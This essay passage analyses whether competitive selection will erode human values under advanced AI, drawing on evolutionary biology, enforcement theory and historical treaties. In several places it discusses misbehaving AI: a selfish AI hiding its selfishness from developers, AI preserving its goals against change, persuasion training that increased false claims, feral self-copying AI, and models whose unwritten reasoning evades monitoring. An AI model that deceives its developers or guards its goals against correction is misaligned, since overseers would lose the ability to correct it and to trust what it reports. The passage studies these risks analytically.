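The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some variants spread faster, including dog breeding. But the claim that selection produces selfishness is based on selection in the wild, where nobody chooses the winners. Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, such as how accurately it copies, whether small changes in design have small effects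 on success, and how far success depends on a competitor's own features.

By these standards, the development of AI is a marginal case. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent tangle, and new systems may differ greatly from old ones. Most importantly, people decide which systems to build and release. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI to domestic animals. Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs as much as for wolves, but breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. Domestication means that the breeders' wishes determine the result. That result can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs, and armies may want deadly AI.

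Hendrycks could answer that a clever AI would hide its selfishness from its developers. Boudry and Friederich object that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so selection would not explain where its selfishness came from. A calculation supports them. Suppose that 90 of 100 systems are harmless, nine are openly selfish and one hides its selfishness. If developers remove the nine, the share of systems with hidden selfishness rises only from 1% to about 1.1%. Hidden selfishness would come to dominate only if it also made systems more successful, generation after generation, without alerting the developers.

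Competition between breeders is a bigger problem for the comparison. In an experiment published in 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised commercial chicken breeds from three different periods on the same feed. At eight weeks, birds of a 2005 breed weighed more than four times as much as birds of a 1957 breed, and fast-growing chickens often have trouble walking. The breeders had foresight and complete control over which birds reproduced, and they used both to produce what buyers paid for. A breeder who put the birds' comfort first would have had higher costs. Domestication therefore preserves a value only if the breeders want it and can afford it.

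Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete on their safety records, and the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation. But safety helped airlines win passengers, so it was not a costly value for them. An AI's honesty would have the same protection only if customers or regulators could detect lies about as reliably as they detect crashes.

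Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems, which copy themselves without human control, would probably come to seek survival and dominance if they varied and competed for computers and money over many generations. They doubt, though, that very intelligent systems would let this happen to themselves, since such systems could plan their own development. That is plausible for one system, or for several that cooperate. But competing systems might each plan carefully and still have to either give up something they valued or lose to a rival.

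### Institutions that no longer need people

Human values could lose ground even if every AI remained obedient. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated and content, as in some states funded by oil. Firms and governments that keep relying on people fall behind their competitors. The losses also reinforce one another, because people with less income have less political influence to protect it.

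On this account, institutions care about people only because they need them, and AI would remove that need. However, people will begin this transition owning nearly all the wealth and holding all the votes. Carlsmith's distinction between labour and the values that direct it implies that they do not have to work to remain in charge. The argument therefore depends on whether property and political rights would last once their holders had nothing else to bargain with.

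### Goals with error correction

An agent that plans ahead has a reason to keep its goals. Suppose someone offers a mother a pill that would double her income but make her indifferent to her children. She should refuse, because she would then spend nothing on them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines in 2008. A system can expect its goal to be achieved less fully if its successors have a different one, so it has a reason to make sure that they share its goal.

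Digital systems could be much better than people at preserving their values. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age or die, could store complicated values with digital error correction, and could return to an earlier state if their goals changed.

The simplest form of error correction keeps three copies of a record and takes a majority vote on each digit. Let p be the chance that any one copy has a given digit wrong, and suppose the copies fail independently. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies do, which has a probability of

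3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For small p this is about 3p², so an error rate of one in a million becomes three in a trillion. In a record of a billion binary digits, a single copy would contain about 1,000 errors on average, and the vote would reduce that to 0.003. If the system repaired all three copies after each vote, it could repeat the process a million times and any given digit would have only about a three in a million chance of having changed. Without the vote, that digit would have a 63% chance of at least one error.

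The result depends on the copies failing independently. If a software fault or an attacker has a one in a billion chance of changing all three in the same way, that risk is over 300 times larger than the risk from independent failures that remains after the vote. A vote also preserves any mistakes in the original, including a slightly wrong goal given to the system by a developer.

A redesign is harder to check than a copy because a new version with a different structure will not match the old one digit by digit, so the agent has to work out what goal the new version has. If each redesign has a 1% chance of changing the goal, the original goal has a 37% chance of surviving 100 redesigns. If the agent could detect and reverse nine out of ten changes, that chance would be 90%.

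Foresight protects an agent's goals from accidental change, but the agent might still choose to change them if offered a good enough bargain. Suppose it expects to end up with 1% of the world's resources if it keeps its goals. If it adopts goals that a powerful rival finds acceptable, it expects 50%, and a tenth of that would still go to what it originally wanted. Its original goals would then receive 5% of the world's resources, five times as much as if it had kept them.

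Nor does protection of this kind favour human values in particular. Locusts can use error correction too.

### Evidence from current AI systems

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training AI to win over an audience makes it less honest. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Another AI model simulated 20 people with different biographies, each of whom chose between two messages. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

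For each task, the researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and used another AI model to check for false or misleading content. The table shows the results of the second version. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
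| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both versions of the training, harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. The trained Llama was also more persuasive to people, who preferred its sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

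The experiment fits the argument from competition in one respect, because honesty mostly declined when nobody rewarded the models for either honesty or lying. Some of the changes are tiny, however. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 in 1,024 to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. It is also unclear whether dishonesty helped the models win, since Llama became more persuasive on social media while making fewer false claims.

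The results were weaker when El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of with biographies, and harmful content rose in 13 of 20 comparisons. Misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased every time, but false claims in election statements did not change on average. The simulated audience could not check facts or punish a seller who had lied before. Real buyers can sometimes do both, and developers can train models to be honest as well as persuasive. The study therefore shows how a value can erode when nobody selects for it, but it does not show that competition must eliminate that value.

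AI is also speeding up the search for better designs. The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluation group that spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

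Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. If so, progress without that help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

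People still decide which models to train and release, so this is faster breeding in Boudry and Friederich's sense and not yet a system that redesigns itself. The speed-up is also in tasks whose results are easy to score. Competition may therefore remove slack first where developers can measure success, and later in work such as raising children or governing a country, where people disagree about what counts as success.

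Protecting goals through a redesign requires checking them, which developers can do only partly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models used to aim mainly at fully understanding how they work. The team now puts more effort into research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as tools that inspect a model's internal activity for bad intentions it does not put into words.

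The need for such tools is growing. Developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Developers can verify that a copy of a model is exact, but they cannot yet verify that the model's successor has the same goals. Future systems might be better at inspecting themselves, though more complicated systems may also be harder to inspect.

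### Which kinds of slack would remain

Self-redesign most threatens slack that exists because nobody has found a better design. This includes by-products, leftover traits, and values that persist because the steps towards a better design would first lower fitness. Some of these may still survive if better designs are hard to find, but that difficulty would not protect values that simply use up resources.

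If two designs do equally well in every respect, no designer, however intelligent, can gain by switching. But with better measurement, designers will probably find that many designs that seemed tied differ slightly.

The effect on surplus depends on how easily rivals can copy. If progress doubles in speed, a six-month lead puts a firm as far ahead as a year's lead used to, so the firm can spend more on whatever its owners value. But it may lose that lead in a day if a rival steals the file that contains its best system. Distance also protects less against competitors that can travel as data, since a program can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second. On Earth, shelter from such competitors depends on computers whose owners control what gets in.

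Slack that rests on foresight does not depend on rivals being ignorant. An agent that postpones acting on its values can adopt each new strategy its rivals discover, and a cleverer rival gains nothing by knowing about the plan unless it can act on that knowledge. This slack is vulnerable because the agent needs time to check that its successors keep its values. Suppose each redesign doubles an agent's output and takes a year, and checking takes one more week. A rival that skips the check will have twice the agent's output after 53 years. If a redesign takes four weeks and the check still takes one, the rival will be that far ahead after 20 weeks. To keep their values at that speed, agents would need checks that speed up along with the redesigns, or rivals that agree to wait for them.

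## Limits on competition that are imposed on purpose

Competitors who need time to check their successors' values could agree to wait for one another. A limit that everyone observes gives all of them slack, because nobody falls behind by waiting. But anyone who breaks the limit gains an advantage over the others, so it lasts only if something offsets that advantage.

### When a limit holds

Let g be the gain from breaking a rule, p the chance of getting caught and F the penalty. An offender gains g and can expect to lose p × F on average, so the limit holds when

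p × F > g.

In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, offenders weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the penalty and the chance of being caught. If a factory gains £1,000 by breaking a rule and inspectors catch one offender in ten, the penalty has to exceed £10,000 to deter it. If they catch one in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed £100,000. If they catch one in ten and also take back the gain, a penalty of just over £9,000 is enough.

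A penalty cannot take more than a firm owns. If breaking a rule would add 20% to a firm's value, inspectors have to catch more than one offender in five to deter it, even if they destroy every firm they catch. No penalty is large enough to deter a firm if the gain would let it overpower the enforcer.

The same comparison applies when nobody calculates anything. Suppose cheats gain 5% per generation from cheating and lose an average of 4.9% to punishment. They still grow by 0.1% per generation, but take about 4,600 generations to rise from 1% of the population to half, compared with 94 if nobody punished them. Weak enforcement can therefore delay the loss of a costly value for a long time without preventing it.

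Someone also has to do the watching and punishing, which uses up resources, and each competitor would rather leave that work to the others.

### How bodies restrain their cells

A heart cell that stays in place and beats gives up the chance to multiply. *Cancer across the tree of life* describes cancer as cheating by cells that do not give up that chance. Complex multicellular life has evolved at least seven times, and each time it needed a way to suppress such cheats. According to *Principles of cooperation across systems*, cancer cells break five rules: they multiply when they should not, fail to die when they should, stop doing their jobs, take too many resources and damage their surroundings.

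*Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution* describes how bodies enforce these rules. Genes such as TP53 respond to damaged DNA by stopping the cell from dividing or making it destroy itself. Stem cells, which renew the body's tissues, sit in protected pockets that control how often they divide. Their offspring specialise and eventually die, so few lines of cells live long enough to collect many dangerous mutations. The immune system attacks abnormal cells that get past these controls. *Studies On Slack* adds that most lines of cells can divide only a limited number of times, so a line that divides constantly soon reaches its limit.

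The body kills rogue cells, but it has to catch a large share of them because the rest multiply. Suppose each rogue cell splits in two unless the body destroys it first. A rogue cell's line is certain to die out only if each cell in it has at least an even chance of being destroyed before it divides. If the chance is 40%, one line in three keeps growing.

Larger animals have more cells to police. *Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk* notes that whales weigh about 1,000 times as much as humans but do not have a correspondingly high risk of cancer, and that elephants have 20 copies of the TP53 gene, of which humans have one. In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that larger species do get more cancer, contrary to a common belief, and that birds and mammals evolved tighter control of cell growth as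 their body size changed. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied in *Paradoxical indeed* that Richard Peto had only predicted that risk should rise in proportion to the number of cells. The dispute is about what counts as a paradox, and stronger policing in larger animals fits either view. The policing is still imperfect, since cancer causes about one in six human deaths.

### Groups whose members police one another

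An animal's cells share nearly all their genes, and most of them can contribute to the next generation only by helping the whole animal reproduce. Members of looser groups have more to gain by competing with one another. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asked how such groups could come to restrain their members. In the simplest version of his model, an individual has a level of competitiveness, z, and puts an amount of effort, a, into policing its neighbours, at a cost of c per unit. Its fitness is

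(1 − ca) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄],

where a bar marks the group's average. The first factor is the individual's vigour after paying for its policing. The second is its share of the group's resources, of which policing divides a proportion ā equally and leaves the rest to the most competitive. The third is the group's total success, which unpoliced competition reduces.

Let r be the members' genetic relatedness to their group, which is 1 for clones and 0 for strangers. Without policing, competitiveness settles at 1 − r and average fitness at r. Siblings with a relatedness of 0.5 therefore waste half of what their group could achieve, and strangers waste nearly all of it. A little policing then reduces an individual's fitness in proportion to cr, while its benefit to the individual and its relatives is proportional to r(1 − r). Policing spreads if the benefit is larger, which means

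r < 1 − c.

If c is 0.1, policing spreads in any group with relatedness below 0.9. Policing is less useful among close relatives, who already restrain themselves. *The evolution of competition and policing* reports that wasp data fit this prediction, with the most policing in the least related groups.

The result for strangers depends on an assumption that policing reduces fitness less in a group ruined by selfishness, because its members have less to lose. *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* drops this assumption and finds that policing spreads only at intermediate relatedness. For example, if policing reduces fitness by a fixed 0.16, it spreads only when r(1 − r) exceeds 0.16, which requires relatedness (r) between 0.2 and 0.8. Strangers would then need some other reason to start policing one another, such as a contract or a common enemy.

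In *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Frank (2003) adds that the strongest members should do most of the policing, because policing harms them less. Small differences in members' resources can lead to large differences in how much they police.

Policing does not always help the group. In some bees and wasps, workers eat eggs that other workers have laid. Frank calculates that selection can favour this when the queen mates with more than two males, because workers are then more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. The policing changes whose sons survive but may not make the colony more productive.

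Removing the gain from competition can work as well as punishing it. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, each chromosome in a pair normally has an equal chance of being passed on. Neither can beat its partner, so both benefit only when the whole animal succeeds. Similarly, some research funders have awarded grants by lottery, which leaves applicants less reason to spend months polishing a proposal. A lottery needs less policing than a contest, but someone still has to make sure the draw is fair.

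### Competition between groups

Alexander explains in *Studies On Slack* how rules like these could arise without anyone designing them. He imagines competition on two layers, as when cells compete within bodies that compete with one another, or employees compete within companies that compete for customers. If executives spend all their time on office politics, their company makes worse products and loses to one whose rules reward useful work. Competition between groups therefore favours rules that restrain competition within them. Alexander thinks this requires a shared set of rules and a way to punish those who break them. Foxes have neither, so foxes that breed too fast outnumber the others, even though they all starve when the rabbits run out.

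His example of rules that create slack is academic tenure. If protecting slow projects produces better research, universities that offer tenure should do better than those without it, and tenure should spread. The history fits this only loosely. Europe had universities for centuries before professors in the United States organised to demand job security, and the main American statement on tenure dates from 1940. Tenure spread through negotiation and imitation, and few universities without it had to close first. It may also have spread because it attracts famous professors, whether or not it improves their work.

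Experiments give stronger evidence that selection between groups can work. In an experiment reported in 1976, the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly founded new flour beetle colonies from either his largest or his smallest colonies. After nine rounds, the colonies selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014).

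Alexander tells this story as a warning. He says the experimenters hoped the beetles would limit their families, but the beetles became cannibals instead. Cannibalism did increase in some of the small colonies, but Wade found that in others the beetles developed more slowly or had fewer young. Alexander is right that selecting for small groups rewards anything that keeps numbers down, including eating other beetles' young. But some colonies did evolve to breed less. They had no shared rules or punishments, but an experimenter kept the colonies apart and chose which ones would continue.

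ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes how William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, compared selection within and between groups of caged hens bred for egg production. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, production fell, because those hens were often bullies that stopped their neighbours from laying. Breeding from all the hens in the best cages raised production by 160% in six generations.

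Goldsby and colleagues used self-copying programs in Avida to measure how easily such effects break down. Programs could do any of five tasks and copied themselves faster if they did the task with the highest reward, but groups were more likely to be copied as a whole if their members did a wider variety of tasks.

| Selection | Average number of different tasks per group |
|---|---|
| Within groups only | 0.8 |
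| Within and between groups | 4.5 |
| The same, with contests between groups a fifth as often | 3.9 |
| The same, with 5% of offspring moving to another group | 3.0 |
| The same, with 20% of offspring moving | 2.1 |

Selection between groups preserved roles that put their holders at a disadvantage within their own group, and it still mostly did so when contests were rare. Movement between groups weakened this effect more than rare contests did. A society whose members, money and ideas cross its borders freely may therefore struggle to keep a rule that disadvantages those who obey it.

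Two-layer competition also protects only the values that help a group win. It can explain why countries ban theft, since theft makes a country poorer and weaker. But it cannot protect a value that makes the whole country less competitive unless countries also limit competition among themselves.

### A law that held and a treaty that did not

Britain's early laws on children's hours in cotton mills provided no paid inspectors, and owners mostly ignored the laws. An 1833 Act limited children under 13 to nine hours a day in most textile mills and created four inspectors to enforce the limit. In 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day. Some owners responded by employing them in relays over a day of up to 15 hours, so an inspector who found a woman at her machine in the evening could not easily tell how long she had been working.

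A court ruled in 1850 that relays were legal. Parliament responded by fixing the times between which women and teenagers could work, normally from six in the morning to six in the evening, with an hour and a half for meals. This allowed them to work half an hour longer than before, but inspectors could now detect an offence just by checking the time.

Fines remained small, usually a few pounds per worker. In 1856 the inspectors reported that many owners weighed the chance of being caught and found that they would still have "a considerable balance of gain" even if they were. One owner told an inspector that an extra ten minutes a day was worth £1,000 a year to him. If he had a one in ten chance of being caught each year, only a fine of over £10,000 would have deterred him.

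The limit still survived. Owners might steal minutes, but they could not easily hide an extra two hours from workers who wanted to go home or from rivals who were obeying the law. The limit also harmed the industry less than its opponents had feared. The industry kept growing as hours fell, although the economist Nassau Senior had claimed in 1837 that mills earned all their profit in the last hour of the day. The law did not cover men, but their hours fell too because they could not run the mills alone. In 1874 Parliament cut the textile week to 56½ hours.

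The law did not bind foreign mills. In 1919 the new International Labour Organization adopted a convention that limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 hours a week. Governments could choose whether to ratify it, and Britain never did.

Countries had no government above them to enforce limits on their navies. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to end a race to build battleships. They set tonnage limits in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, agreed to scrap dozens of ships, and with a few exceptions started no new battleships for ten years. This saved all five countries a lot of money.

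The treaty provided no inspectors. Governments could count one another's battleships but could not easily tell how much a ship weighed. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* went to Gibraltar for repairs, and the British discovered that it was well over the limit for its class but took no action. The main penalty for breaking the treaty was that the other countries might start building again, and Britain had little reason to set off a race over one cruiser.

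The signatories also competed in whatever the treaty did not limit. It capped the size of cruisers at 10,000 tons but not their number, and navies began building cruisers up to that size. Britain, the United States and Japan had to limit their cruiser fleets in a second treaty in 1930.

Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits on battleship numbers lapsed at the end of 1936. A year later it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of over 60,000 tons. Japan's naval leaders had come to believe that the freedom to build was worth the risk of a response. They were wrong, because in 1940 the US Congress authorised a 70% expansion of the American navy, which Japan could not match. If the only penalty for breaking an agreement is that the agreement ends, it lasts only while every party expects to be worse off without it.

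### Three ways to stop competition from deciding the future

For Assadi, competition will decide the future unless there is a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong defensive advantage.

A world government would have a monopoly on force, so it could punish any country as Britain punished its mill owners. Countries might create one voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. Assadi estimates that the industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and a similar jump could take a country from 15% to 95%. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time the Earth will remain habitable.

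Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot over each day. Each fisher had a reason to report anyone who took his spot. States have also coordinated successfully to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Assadi names two obstacles that can stop even rational states from agreeing. One is private information, because a state often can't prove its strength without revealing something that would help an enemy. The other is commitment. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could split the disputed land 60–40 instead of fighting, but the favoured country could then use its new land to demand more.

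Deposits could help enforce agreements, since a country that has already handed over a large sum cannot refuse to pay a fine. States might also build machines together to enforce their agreements, but it would be difficult for each to trust that the other had not tampered with them. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote software for checking that countries were dismantling real nuclear warheads. The software had to accept fakes without expert judges spotting the trick in its code, and the winner's program could accept an object with very little nuclear material in it as a real warhead.

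Assadi uses his three conditions to calculate a minimum probability that competition will decide the future. It is the chance that there is no world government, times the chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, times the chance of no strong defensive advantage if there is neither. He gives no figures of his own. If the chances are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21.

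The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist but fail to control competition. These figures also assume that humanity survives. If there is a 10% chance that it does not, the minimum falls to about 19%.

A minimum below 1% requires high confidence that at least one of the three conditions is met. If the chances are equal at each step, each condition would need about a 78% chance of being met when the earlier ones are not. Someone who is 99% sure that one particular condition is met can ignore the other two.

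The calculation depends on the premise that competition will decide the future if all three conditions fail. The weaker kinds of slack, such as slow selection and surplus wealth, mostly delay that result, so they do not refute the premise. The premise could still be false if the values people care about most help their holders compete.

### What control costs

A power strong enough to stop competition could also do great harm. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers a global totalitarian state the worst case for human freedom. Its people would have no other country to compare it with, and the state could stagnate without falling behind a rival. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help the regime survive, because its officials would find it easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes threatened them.

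Even a well-meaning world government might decay. Hanson points out that organisms, firms, legal systems and software all tend to deteriorate with age, and competition normally replaces those that have deteriorated too far. Alexander's two layers lead to the same worry. Competition between companies improves company rules, and competition between countries can improve laws, but a world government has no rivals whose success would show that its rules were bad.

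Carlsmith wants agents like the Locusts restrained, but he finds the possible means frightening, such as bans on creating certain kinds of mind, or limits on reproduction, technology and settling space. He compares such restraints to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He warns that people tend to imagine control in its ideal form, and may instead get an incompetent or tyrannical version that also ends learning and experiment. Enforcers would also need great foresight, since selection can act within a government as well as between its subjects.

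A society that restrains itself may also be helpless against outsiders, as the Moriori were. When a questioner asked whether this applied to aliens, Carlsmith agreed that a restrained civilisation would probably lose to a fully grown power-seeking one, or have to join an arms race against it. He suspects life is so rare that no other civilisation is within reach.

Whether control is worth the risk depends partly on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Suppose unrestrained competition would preserve 30% of the value of the best possible future, good control would preserve all of it, and tyranny would preserve none. Control is then worth attempting only if it has more than a 30% chance of turning out well. Carlsmith notes that even Locusts would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems, and that any mind that can model itself may be conscious. Their world might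 therefore contain more of value than people assume. He still thinks that world could be bad enough to justify some limits. Assadi suggests that coordination between states may be more promising than a world government because it involves less risk of tyranny.

### Proposed limits on AI

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the limits would change over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

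Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expects a limit on perplexity to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. If he is right, developers could obey the limit and still build more capable systems, just as the naval treaties' limits on battleships led to a race to build cruisers. A better measure would make violations easier to detect, but the agreement would also need a penalty larger than the gain from getting ahead.

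Some governments already impose penalties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and those that don't can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. If regulators catch one offender in ten, the maximum fine deters only violations that gain the developer less than 0.3% of turnover. The Act does not limit how capable a model may be.

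The United States has no federal law that limits the capability of AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

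International commitments are weaker still. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in November 2026, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that he gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

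Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).
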